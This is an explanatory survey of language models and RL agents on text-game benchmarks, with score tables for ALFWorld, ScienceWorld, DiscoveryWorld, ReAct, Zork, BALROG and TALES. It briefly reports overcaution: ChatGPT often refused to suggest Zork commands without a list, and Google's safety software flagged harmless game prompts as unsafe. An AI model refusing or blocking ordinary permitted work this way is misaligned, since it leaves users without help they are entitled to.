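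Imitation with a method called DAgger worked better. A program with hand-written rules served as the expert. At every turn, it supplied the command it would have chosen in the agent's situation, so the agent got corrections for positions it had reached through its own mistakes. The expert made all the moves at first, but its share fell to 1% over 50,000 episodes. When a command failed, the game replied "Nothing happens", which gave BUTLER no information, so it would write the same command again and again. After a failure, it therefore tried up to five alternative commands from its own ranking. Without these retries, its success in seen rooms fell from 40% to 19%.

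The following table shows how often a single agent, trained on all six task types in text, completed its tasks:

| Setting | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect vision and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with BUTLER's own vision and movement | 19% | 10% |
| Simulator, own vision and movement, goals worded by people | 8% | 3% |

In seen rooms, almost all of the loss came from vision and movement. With perfect vision and movement, the agent did nearly as well as in text. In unseen rooms, it lost another nine points to differences between the text game and the 3D simulator. For example, the text game lets the agent put a large pot in a microwave that is too small for it in 3D. Agents trained on a single task type did better in text but lost more in the simulator. The best heating agent succeeded in 88% of seen text games, 60% of the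 time in the simulator with perfect vision and movement, and 17% with its own vision and movement. The last row of the table shows that the agent also had trouble with goals written by people. Its training goals came from templates, and people used 66 verbs and 189 nouns that it had never met, such as "chill" and "rag".

These figures don't show whether the agent learned better from text than it would have by practising in the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in text, one in the simulator and one in both, for 50,000 episodes each, and tested all three in the simulator with perfect vision and movement. In unseen rooms, the text agent completed 34.3% of the tasks and the simulator agent 23.1%. In seen rooms, the simulator agent did better, completing 33.6% to the text agent's 27.1%. The agent trained in both did worse than the text agent on each test and no better than the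 simulator agent. So the hypothesis held for new rooms, by about 15 games out of 134, and the text agent also trained about seven times faster. The evidence is modest because the comparison uses each agent's best result during training and removes vision and movement from the problem.

Few researchers now use the 3D half of ALFWorld to test language models. Cui and colleagues describe the text-only version as standard in work on language models. Experimenters often give the model more information than the game provides. For example, the prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten skills the agent can use and the four kinds of room, whereas Cui and colleagues leave the model to find the commands by typing "help".

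### A house that obeys simple physics

In ALFWorld, one "heat" command makes a potato hot, while in ScienceWorld the agent has to bring about such changes through a physical process that takes several turns. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether language models understood the science they could answer questions about. The best models already got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right on school science exams and could predict that an ice cube on a stove will melt, but in ScienceWorld the agent has to find the ice and melt it.

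The world consists of ten connected locations in and around a house, among them a kitchen, a workshop, a greenhouse and an art studio, with up to about 200 types of object. Most tools for writing text games change the world only when the player does something, so Wang and colleagues wrote a new simulator of about 40,000 lines of code in which processes run on their own. It covers several areas of science:

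- **Heat.** Every object has a temperature. Objects in the same container pass heat to each other, a metal pot faster than a ceramic one, and stoves, freezers and the air in the room add or remove heat. Each material has its own melting, boiling and combustion points. A hot object inside a wooden cupboard can set the cupboard on fire, which heats the rest of the kitchen.
- **Electricity.** The agent can wire batteries, solar panels, bulbs and motors into a simple series circuit by joining one terminal to another. Every ordinary object also has two terminals, so a metal fork can take the place of a wire.
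- **Chemistry.** Certain mixtures produce a new substance. Salt and water make salt water, and red and yellow paint make orange.
- **Biology.** Plants and animals go through life stages as long as they have what they need, and a plant without water dies. Some plants have genes for traits such as flower colour, which pass to the next generation when bees carry pollen between flowers.
- **Forces.** A block slides down a slope at a speed that depends on the angle and the surface. The game reports its position in words, for example that it is 60% of the way down.

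ScienceWorld's simulation is only as detailed as an elementary-school lesson. For instance, its circuits have no resistance, and its plants change in distinct stages from seed to seedling to adult.

### Thirty tasks and partial credit

Wang and colleagues took ten topics from the school curriculum and wrote two to four tasks for each:

| Topic | Tasks | What the agent may have to do |
|---|---|---|
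| Changes of state | 4 | Melt, boil or freeze a named substance |
| Measurement | 3 | Find a thermometer and take an object's temperature |
| Electricity | 4 | Power a motor, or test whether something conducts |
| Classification | 4 | Find a living thing and put it in a box |
| Growing plants | 2 | Raise a peach tree from seed |
| Mixtures | 3 | Mix a paint colour from other colours |
| Life spans | 3 | Pick out the longest-lived animal |
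| Life stages | 2 | Point out a plant's stages in order |
| Forces | 3 | Find which of two slopes is steeper |
| Genetics | 2 | Grow two generations of plants to see whether white flowers are a dominant trait |

Each ScienceWorld task has between 10 and 1,400 variations, with 7,200 across all tasks. The variations change the substance or animal, the starting location and the contents of the rooms. Some disable the stove, so the agent has to find another source of heat. Half of the variations are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. The development and test variations include substances, plants and animals that never appear in training.

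The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises in steps. To melt ice, the agent has to "focus on" the ice, a command that signals which object it means to work on, and then turn it into a liquid. It can also earn credit for between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10°C. These subgoals follow the most common method, so they steer the agent towards the stove even though ice left on the counter would also melt. Because of this partial credit, an agent can average well above zero without ever finishing a task.

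An agent can also make a task impossible to complete. Cui and colleagues note that ScienceWorld contains such dead states. For example, a plant may die if the agent forgets to water it, and a material that gets too hot can burn to ash. The player can restart the game on command.

### Does an unknown substance conduct electricity?

One of the electricity tasks comes in two versions that call for the same experiment. In the version that Wang and colleagues print, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, and put it in a blue box if it does and a green box if it doesn't. In the other, the object has a name such as "unknown substance B" and the game assigns its properties at random.

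The agent starts in a random location, walks to the kitchen, focuses on the fork and picks it up. It carries the fork to the workshop, which has a battery, a red light bulb, some wires and the two boxes. It connects the battery's cathode to one end of an orange wire, and one terminal of the fork to the bulb's cathode. To close the loop, it has to connect the free end of the orange wire to the fork's other terminal, and run a second wire from the bulb back to the battery. Then it examines the bulb. If the bulb is on, the fork must conduct, so the agent moves it to the blue box. The score increases along the way, for instance when the agent completes the circuit, and reaches 1.0 at the end.

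A model that knows metals conduct could skip the experiment and put the fork straight into the blue box, but with substance B it has to wire the circuit or guess. A dark bulb is harder to interpret than a lit one, because the cause may be an insulator or a wiring mistake. A careful agent would first test the circuit with a known conductor.

Wang and colleagues designed such pairs to distinguish recalling an answer from finding it by experiment, but the agents of 2022 were too weak to show the difference. The best of them, DRRN, which ranks admissible commands, had an average score of 0.07 with named objects and 0.20 with unknown ones. The agents struggled with basic tasks such as finding their way around the house and putting liquids in containers, so they never got far enough for their knowledge of metals to help.

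### Small agents against large models

DRRN and KG-A2C, the agent with a knowledge graph, learned by playing ScienceWorld. Wang and colleagues compared them with language models that learned from written records of successful play. In CALM, a fine-tuned GPT-2 proposed 30 commands each turn and a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose among them. Two other agents used Macaw, a model that its developers had trained to answer science questions. In behaviour cloning, it learned from about 211,000 examples to predict the expert's next command. The decision transformer learned the same thing but also took in the amount of reward still to come. The average scores over the 30 tasks, on variations that the agents had not trained on, were:

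| Agent | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 1.5 million | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | 5.5 million | 0.11 |
| CALM (GPT-2) | 131 million | 0.05 |
| Behaviour cloning, Macaw-Large | 770 million | 0.17 |
| Behaviour cloning, Macaw-11B | 11 billion | 0.08 |
| Decision transformer, Macaw-Large | 770 million | 0.15 |
| Decision transformer, Macaw-11B | 11 billion | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues' main finding was that DRRN, which practised in the game, scored twice as high as a model with more than 7,000 times as many parameters that was trained only on text records of the game. They took this as evidence that agents need to learn science by doing it. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the 770-million-parameter version of Macaw, trained on the same kind of records, matched DRRN. Something other than learning from text must therefore have held back the largest model, and Wang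 and colleagues could not rule out that they had trained it with unsuitable settings. All the scores were very low. On the easiest task, finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box, an agent that chose admissible commands at random scored 0.63, more than any trained agent.

Larger models did eventually do better on ScienceWorld. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82 points out of 100 in tests by Cui and colleagues, without any training on the game.

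### How the two environments compare

Cui and colleagues' description of the games in TALES makes the differences plain:

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Games in TALES | 12 | 30 |
| Average length of a walkthrough | 5.83 commands | 41.67 commands |
| Command patterns listed by "help" | 13 | 26 |
| Reply to a failed command | Always the same | Depends on the error |
| Synonyms for commands | Not accepted | Accepted |
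| Reward | 1 point, at the end | Credit for subgoals along the way |
| Dead states | No | Yes |
| Ways to heat something | The "heat" command | Any heat source in the simulation, such as the oven or the blast furnace |

A ScienceWorld task takes about seven times as many commands as an ALFWorld task and offers more ways to succeed and to fail. ALFWorld is harder in one respect, because it gives the agent so little feedback on its mistakes. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, if a command could refer to either of two apples, the game shows the agent a numbered list to choose from.

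ScienceWorld also requires less searching than its ten locations might suggest. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on 24 of its task types, notes that the objects needed for a task turn up in far fewer different places than in ALFWorld. Finding an object such as a cloth is most of the task in ALFWorld, whereas a ScienceWorld agent can have a good idea of where to look for a thermometer and still not know how to use it to complete the task.

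### DiscoveryWorld

A ScienceWorld task usually has a plain goal and a method familiar from school, such as putting water in the freezer to make ice. In *DISCOVERYWORLD*, Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on ScienceWorld, tried to build a world in which the agent first has to work out what to investigate. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes, including chemistry, archaeology, rocket science and translating an unknown language, with three levels of difficulty per theme and five variations per level. The agent moves around a 32 by 32 grid and receives a structured list of nearby objects, with an optional picture. It can take 14 kinds of action, fewer than in ScienceWorld, and has up to 1,000 steps for the harder tasks, ten times the limit Wang and colleagues set there.

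In the Reactor Lab theme, the agent has to start some reactors by setting each one to the resonance frequency of its crystal. It can measure crystals with several instruments, but only one of the measurements matters. The agent is not told which one, or that the frequency depends on it linearly. In one variation, the frequency is 96 times the densitometer reading plus 102. An agent that has measured enough crystals can fit this line and calculate that a crystal with a reading of 5 needs a frequency of 582.

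An agent could also start the reactors by trying one frequency after another. Jansen and colleagues therefore score separately whether the agent completed the task, how many of the relevant steps it took (such as examining every crystal with the right instrument), and whether it stated the correct explanation. A language model or a person marks the explanation by answering questions such as whether the agent's notes give the formula.

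Eleven people with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science attempted the tasks at the two higher levels. They completed 66% and scored 55% for explanation. Some resorted to brute force when they got stuck. On the middle level of Reactor Lab, they completed 60% of the attempts but scored only 36% for explaining the result.

The AI agents, all built on GPT-4o, did much worse. The agent that completed the most tasks used ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action. It completed 38% of the easy tasks and 18% at each of the higher levels, and it never started the reactors at any level. Another agent, which kept a running record of its hypotheses and measurements, scored highest on explanation, with 34% on the easy tasks and 8% on the hardest.

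Jansen and colleagues added ten simple tests to find out whether the agents failed at science or at getting around. The ReAct agent completed a conversation with another character in every attempt and measured an object correctly in 60% of attempts. It succeeded only 20% of the time when it had to move through a series of doors, find a particular room in a house, or deal with a moving character. In the scientific tasks, the agents could teleport to important places, which removed much of the difficulty of getting around, but they still failed at most of the tasks.

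## Why does the language matter less to a language model?

Before about 2022, researchers put much of their effort into making up for the fact that their text-game agents knew almost no English. Jericho's command templates and lists of admissible commands serve this purpose. An RL agent usually started as a network that had read nothing, and it learned whatever it came to know about words from the score. A large language model has read an enormous amount of English before it enters its first room. How much this helps depends on what the player has to do with the language:

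| Difficulty | RL agent that starts from nothing | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a description | Learns which texts tend to come before points | Understands most sentences, including new ones |
| Writing a command that the parser accepts | Tries combinations of words, nearly all useless, unless it gets a list | Writes "take lantern" at once |
| Knowing what an object is good for | Has to try things out to learn that lanterns light up and doors open | Knows what lanterns do, and where in a house to look for one |
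| Coping with invented words, such as "grue" | Treats them like all other words, since every word starts out meaningless | Has to infer the meaning, or remember it from reading about the game |

Invented words are the one case where a pretrained model has no ready-made answer, but it can still use the words around them. In a dark room, Zork prints "It is pitch black. You are likely to be eaten by a grue." Anyone who reads English can tell that grues are dangerous and that it's wise to leave. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT reached such a room and recommended going back down to the kitchen. It had also read about Zork, so the warning may not be the only reason for its answer. An RL agent has to be eaten, probably many times, before it learns to avoid the dark room.

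### Did the trained agents use meaning at all?

Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Princeton, led three studies that trace the change from trained agents to language models. In one of them, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested how much an RL agent's score depends on the meaning of the text. They used DRRN, the agent that ranks admissible commands, and trained it on 12 Jericho games for 100,000 steps each. They then trained three altered versions:

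- **Location only.** The agent saw the name of the room, such as "Living Room", and none of the description. The commands stayed in English.
- **Codes.** A formula turned every observation and every command into a number. "Move rug" became 0x3a04. The same text always gave the same code, but two descriptions that differed by one word got unrelated codes. The agent could recognise a situation it had been in before and could not tell that two situations were similar.
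- **Reconstruction.** The agent saw the full text and had an extra task. From the observations before and after a command, it had to work out what the command was and write it in words. It also earned a bonus for reaching situations where it did this badly, which encouraged it to explore.

A person would find the coded version unplayable, but DRRN did about as well as before:

| Version | Average share of the maximum score, 12 games | Final score on Zork I | Highest score seen on Zork I |
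|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 39.4 | 53 |
| Location only | 12% | 29 | 46 |
| Codes | 25% | 35.5 | 50 |
| Full text with reconstruction | 23% | 43.1 | 87 |

The coded version finished lower than ordinary DRRN only on Zork I, and on Pentari it scored nearly twice as much. So the agent had been using the descriptions mainly as labels. It still needed their details to tell some situations apart, which the location-only version couldn't do. For example, Zork's living room has the same name before and after the player moves the rug.

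Yao and colleagues attributed this to the experimental setup. The agent trained on the same game it was tested on, the rewards were nearly always the same across episodes, and Jericho's list kept the choices few enough to memorise. Varying the random events between episodes lowered scores on a few games, but the coded and ordinary agents still did about equally well.

They also tested whether the agents had learned anything about English that would help in a similar game. They kept the part of each agent that had learned to process text on Zork I and retrained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. Ordinary DRRN did worse than the version with codes, which had learned nothing about text. The reconstruction version reached about 1 point out of 7, more than twice what agents trained from scratch on Zork III got in ten times as many steps. This is some evidence that an RL agent can learn useful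 language if its training requires it, though the scores are tiny. The same version's record on Zork I is harder to interpret because the exploration bonus could explain it.

The study covers one kind of agent, and only games in which that agent could score. An LLM would presumably do terribly at Zork with its text replaced by codes, at least at first. It gets one or a few attempts rather than thousands, and it relies mostly on already knowing what things like rugs and lanterns are. Meaning therefore matters more to an LLM than it did to DRRN, even though the LLM has less trouble with the language.

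### Letting a language model suggest the commands

Guessing what to do with an object was a research topic of its own before LLMs. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) describes a program that scored possible commands from the words in the description. In the game Detective, it came to a closet with a gun on the floor, and the game's text advised taking it. The program ranked "get gun" first and "drop gun" second, although it wasn't holding the gun yet. It also used related words to find possible actions. Because a gun is a weapon, and a knife is a weapon that people sharpen, it included sharpening the gun as a possibility.

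Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, used a language model to guess which commands to try in a game. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group of people who play interactive fiction together. The transcripts cover 590 games and gave 223,527 examples of a situation and the command the players chose in it. Yao and colleagues left out every transcript of the 28 Jericho games they used for testing.

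The resulting model, CALM, takes the last two observations and the command between them as input and generates the 30 commands it rates most likely. DRRN then picks one. During a million steps of play, DRRN learns from the game's rewards which suggestions to choose, while CALM stays fixed. In Zork's living room, combining words at random gives commands like "eat troll with egg", while CALM's suggestions include "turn on lantern", "open case" and "move rug", which uncovers the trap door.

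The agents' average scores over the 28 games, as a share of each game's maximum, were:

| Agent | Source of the commands | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Jericho's list of admissible commands | 13.0% |
| KG-A2C | Templates, with Jericho's list as a guide in training | 10.8% |
| CALM with DRRN | GPT-2, trained on the transcripts | 9.4% |
| The same, without GPT-2's earlier training on web text | A network that had read only the transcripts | 6.8% |
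| NAIL | Hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| CALM with word counts | Verbs and nouns that often go together in the transcripts | 5.5% |
| CALM, choosing at random | GPT-2, trained on the transcripts | 1.8% |

CALM came close to KG-A2C without any help from Jericho, and on eight games it beat both agents that had that help. Yao and colleagues suggest that it benefited from leaving out commands that are admissible but that no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword". Pretraining GPT-2 on general text before training it on transcripts added 2.6 percentage points to the score.

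Two of the variants limit what one can conclude. GPT-2 without fine-tuning failed to produce commands that the games could parse, so a language model of 2020 still had to learn the form of a command from the transcripts. When a random choice replaced DRRN, the agent scored almost no points. Sensible suggestions made the search much smaller, but the agent still needed a way to choose the ones that led to progress.

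### ReAct: a few examples in place of training

By 2022 researchers could skip the training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. They put two worked examples of the relevant kind of chore in the prompt and had the model play the 134 "unseen" ALFWorld games.

Yao and colleagues expand the agent's possible outputs from the game's commands $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all pieces of language. They call a piece of language a thought. A thought doesn't go to the game and gets no reply; it only joins the text that the model sees on later turns. In the ALFWorld examples, the thoughts contained a breakdown of the goal into steps, a record of which steps were complete, and reasoning about where an object was likely to be. For comparison, they removed the thoughts from the same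 examples and left the commands.

Since results depend on which examples go into the prompt, they made six prompts for each type of chore. The best scores, in per cent, were:

| Task type | BUTLER | Commands only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 46 | 88 | 92 |
| Examine in light | 22 | 72 | 78 |
| Clean and place | 39 | 42 | 58 |
| Heat and place | 74 | 74 | 96 |
| Cool and place | 100 | 67 | 86 |
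| Pick two and place | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| All | 37 | 45 | 71 |

ReAct averaged 57% over its prompts, and even its worst one reached 48%. BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained in ALFWorld itself, learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations. The model that wrote only commands also beat BUTLER overall, which shows how much general reading helped with household tasks. Shridhar and colleagues had hoped that their agent would learn from text games where people keep things, and PaLM had already learned this from its training text. Without thoughts, though, it lost track of the state of the game. In one example it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

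The figure of 37% makes BUTLER look weaker than it was. Weighting the best result for each game type by the number of games gives BUTLER about 52%, the commands-only prompt 64% and ReAct 76%, so the order is the same but the gaps are smaller. Yao and colleagues also mention a stronger trained agent that they left out, a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ALFWorld's 3,553 training games. It did much better than BUTLER, but was one model for all six types. The examples in the prompt also showed PaLM what ALFWorld's commands look like, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can discover them. Later critics also dispute why the prompts worked, and attribute the gains to the resemblance between the examples and the test games.

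### ChatGPT plays Zork

Household chores are a favourable case because common sense covers most of what the agent needs. Tsai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a much harder game, Zork I. A person copied each game message into the chat and typed ChatGPT's choice into the game.

ChatGPT started Zork well by choosing to open the mailbox. It explained that adventure games often require exploring, that the mailbox might hold clues, and that opening it carried little risk. But it scored 10 points out of 350, about the same as NAIL, the agent with hand-written rules. Agents that had practised on the game for thousands of episodes scored between 32.6 and 38.8. When the experimenters reminded ChatGPT each turn of its last command and current score, it got 15.

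Trouble with the parser can't explain this result, because the experimenters gave ChatGPT Jericho's list of admissible commands every turn. They did this after finding that ChatGPT often refused to suggest a command without the list. Like DRRN, ChatGPT only had to read a paragraph and pick a command from a list. It was far better than DRRN at reading but scored less than a third as many points.

Tsai and colleagues showed ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and then asked where various moves would lead. For moves that appeared in the walkthrough, it answered 75% of the one-step questions and 50% of the two-step questions correctly, but only 29% and 10% when the same routes were reversed. ChatGPT could often repeat that going north from the cellar leads to the troll room, but it hadn't combined the rooms into a map.

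Tsai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT at each of the 70 steps what its next goal should be, and judged only 17 of the answers good. When the player had just climbed halfway down a canyon wall, ChatGPT proposed climbing back up. The description of the ledge mentions a climbable cliff above, and Tsai and colleagues think ChatGPT picked up on that phrase. Its fluency may even have done harm here, since the answer followed from the text but ignored where the player had come from.

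Some of the trouble came from ChatGPT's habits as a chatbot. At one point it stopped choosing commands and began asking the experimenters to pick one from the list. With stronger hints, it scored 35 points, or 40 with the reminders as well, slightly more than the best trained agent. It's hard to tell how much of that score was due to the experimenters' help.

Newer models write their own commands, but they can still choose actions that sound sensible and make little progress. In one of Gerrits's runs from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to bring its treasures to the trophy case in the living room. It could climb the chimney to get there only with a light load, so it dropped a painting and a bag that probably counted as treasures, climbed up with its sword and lantern, and arrived at the trophy case with nothing to put in it. It then went back for the treasures through the trap door,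 which slammed shut behind it, as it had before. The parser accepted all of these commands, and each of the model's thoughts reads like a reasonable next step.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, including the dungeon game NetHack. When asked about rotten food in NetHack, GPT-4o correctly described it as very dangerous, but it often died from eating some while playing.

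### What else makes text convenient

A text game gives a language model input in the form it handles best. In a game with pictures, an agent can fail because it misjudged where a wall is, and the experimenter may not be able to tell this from a planning failure.

Paglieri and colleagues measured this directly. Five of their six games normally appear as pictures, so they used software that describes the scene in words. Epoch AI's *BALROG*, a guide to the benchmark, gives an example: "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward". Each model played once with the description alone and once with the same description plus an image of the current scene. TextWorld, the sixth game, has no pictures and appears only in the text results. The scores, out of 100, were:

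| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

Several models did worse with the image even though they still had the full text description. The comparison is complicated because the image runs left out TextWorld. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on that game in text because Google's software flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. If the six games count equally, its text score on the other five was about 25.2, so the images made almost no difference. GPT-4o's fall is too large to explain this way. It would have needed to score about 81 on TextWorld, where Paglieri and colleagues saw agents wander through rooms they had already searched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does seem to have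 gained from the images, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that its training on operating a computer helped.

These models date from 2024, so we can infer little from the results about how well current ones see. But developers still often bypass the screen. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that OpenAI's model cleared the game's starting area for orcs in 40 minutes without dying, working from the data the server sends, not from the picture. NetHack runs in a text terminal and draws its map with letters and symbols. No model in the 2024 tests got more than about 1.6% of the way through it. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes how GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, with a harness it had written itself and access to the game's source code.

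Text games also need little computing power. A researcher can run many copies of BALROG's games at once. Paglieri and colleagues contrast them with environments based on Minecraft, which are demanding to run and depend on images. The simulator tracks the exact state of the game, so it can check whether the agent put the cloth in the bathtub without a human judge.

The transcript of a text game is also a complete record of what the agent could have known at each turn. If an agent searches the same drawer twice, a researcher can check whether it had already read that the drawer was empty. But transcripts can be long, and a single human game of NetHack can take more than 700,000 tokens, which made it too expensive for Paglieri and colleagues to put whole example games into the prompt.

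### Where wording still costs points

If language matters less to an LLM, making the language easier should hardly raise its score. Easier language greatly raised the scores of RL agents such as KG-A2C, which scored nothing without Jericho's list in training. For LLMs, the closest thing to a direct test is Gerrits's comparison of a basic prompt with one based on Zork's manual. The models did no better when they had the manual's list of commands. With only five runs for each model and prompt, the comparison could have missed a modest gain, but the commands can't have been the main obstacle for models that averaged below 10%.

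Models also understood the words of a game they could not have read about, but their mistakes show that "language difficulty" is hard to separate from other kinds. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026), by the blogger derekjames, describes a home-made adventure with ten rooms. The player has to turn a crank that rotates another room until its two openings line up with the doorways around it. A diagram beside the crank shows the directions in green or red. Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 could read the diagram but misunderstood what it referred to. They almost always took a green S to mean that they could now leave some room by going south, when it meant that the rotating room now had an open connection to the room south of it, where the player might be waiting to come in. According to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a harness with Claude Opus 5 later finished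 the game.

Parsers can still reject a fluent writer's commands. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) describes the parsers of Zork's era as rigid programs that rejected anything outside their fixed vocabulary, which was far smaller than an LLM's. ALFWorld is just as strict and accepts no synonyms. The effect of an invalid command depends on the harness. In BALROG, the agent learns that its command was invalid, and the software then carries out a default move, which may be to do nothing or to go north, so a badly worded command can send the agent somewhere it didn't mean to go. *Real-Time World Crafting* proposes using LLMs on the game's side, to interpret whatever the player types.

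Error messages, such as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens", matter too. *GPTNT* (2026) tested models on a bomb-defusal game that uses images and runs in real time. When a model's reply contained no usable action, the software skipped its turn and explained why. If the message was phrased as an instruction, such as "produce a valid action", models tended to try the same action again, although the situation had changed in the meantime. Even a gentle reminder to check the output had this effect. The developers therefore had to write messages that reported the failure without telling the model what to do. Models are also sensitive to the wording of examples in a prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that replacing words in ReAct's examples with synonyms was enough to lower scores on ALFWorld.

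A few puzzles depend on a particular word, and on these the score can overstate a model's ability. In one loud room in Zork I, the player can't take the platinum treasure without first typing "echo". In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) saw models walk into the room and type the word immediately, with no sign of having worked it out, so they had evidently read the solution somewhere. DeepSeek, however, mostly made up its own version of Zork and was never able to play the real one.

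Aiken's harness can change the facts of the game, so that the jewelled egg in the tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. A model that plays the altered game has to rely on the text it is given. As of April 2026, Aiken had not published results from altered games.

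## How well do language models play now?

The best models now win nearly every cooking, household and school-science game that researchers generate by computer. They do worse at games that people wrote for entertainment. In TALES, a test that covers 122 games of all these kinds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra collects about a quarter of the points in the human-written games in its first 100 commands and two-thirds in 500. TextQuests, the other large test, uses only Infocom's games and runs each model with and without the official hints.

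### One prompt for 122 games

Cui and colleagues took games from five sources and gave every model the same short prompt, with no list of commands, no notepad and no map:

| Source | Games | Average walkthrough | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 commands | Cooks a meal from a recipe |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | Plays small generated games with a strict parser |
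| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | Does a household chore |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | Carries out a school science task |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | Plays a game that a person wrote |

The cooking games get harder in steps. According to Microsoft, whose researchers helped build TALES, the easiest has one room and a one-ingredient recipe, and takes 7 commands. The hardest has 12 rooms and a three-ingredient recipe, and takes 44.

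A model's score on a game is the share of available points it collects within 100 commands. Cui and colleagues ran each model five times on each game and averaged the results. They tested 76 configurations, counting o3 at low, medium and high reasoning effort as three, and published 47,022 transcripts.

Every game counts equally toward the overall score, and 68 of the 122 come from the four generated sets. A model that won all of those and scored nothing in Jericho would therefore get 55.7 out of 100. Cui and colleagues compare this to an exam in which easy questions make up most of the marks. As a result, the strongest models' overall scores are closer together than their scores on the hard games.

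These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Jericho | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 24.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 20.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.8 | 19.0 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
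| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 100 | 94.7 | 100 | 95.2 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 58.7 | 15.7 | 100 | 91.9 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.4 | 9.6 | 95.5 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 5.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 1.8 | 56.5 | 73.6 | 0 | 27.2 |
| Following the walkthrough | 81.5 | 58.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only on Jericho, skipping the generated games. If GPT-6 Astra won every generated game, its overall score would be about 67, less than three points above Claude Fable 5's.

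### Which environments the models have used up

ALFWorld and the cooking games no longer distinguish between the leading models. Nine model configurations finished all 12 ALFWorld games in the TALES selection in every run. In 2020, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on ALFWorld finished 35% of its games in unfamiliar rooms, and GPT-4o later finished 57% of the 12 TALES games without training on them.

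ALFWorld still separates models further down the ranking, where about a third of the configurations never finished a single game. It gives no partial credit and no useful error messages, so a model that can't work out the commands scores zero. This happens even to generally capable models. DeepSeek-R1, an open model known for its mathematics, scored zero, as did Claude Haiku 4.5, although the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 27%.

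Scores on ScienceWorld are now close to the maximum. The ten best configurations overall scored between 90% and 96% on it, while the best agent of 2022 averaged 17%. No model has reached 100%, and the order at the top hardly matches the models' strength, with Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Differences this small are weak evidence of which of two current models is the better agent. TextWorldExpress leaves more room for improvement, since the top ten range from 82% to 100%.

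The models got these results with no help beyond the short prompt. Researchers who still report ALFWorld scores for new prompting or memory methods therefore have to use weaker models, because otherwise the methods have nothing to improve.

### Simon Says

Cui and colleagues also wrote a new game, Simon Says, and advise developers to stop testing if their model can't play it. In the basic version, the game gives an action each turn and the model repeats it. In the version with memory, the game lists all the actions at the start and the model has to carry them out in order. Each correct action earns a point, and any mistake restarts the game.

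The Simon Says games in TALES require no planning or knowledge of the world. A model has to answer in the right form, keep its place in a list, and not get distracted by its own growing transcript. Yet a model's average score on these games correlates with its score on the whole of TALES at 0.79, which statistically accounts for a little over 60% of the variation between models ($0.79^2 \approx 0.62$).

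The correlation would probably be lower among the leading models alone, because the 76 configurations include models with fewer than a billion parameters that score close to zero on everything, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Simon Says is useful for screening out models that can't follow a list before paying for thousands of turns of Zork, but it can't help anyone choose between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

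### How much of Jericho fits into 100 commands

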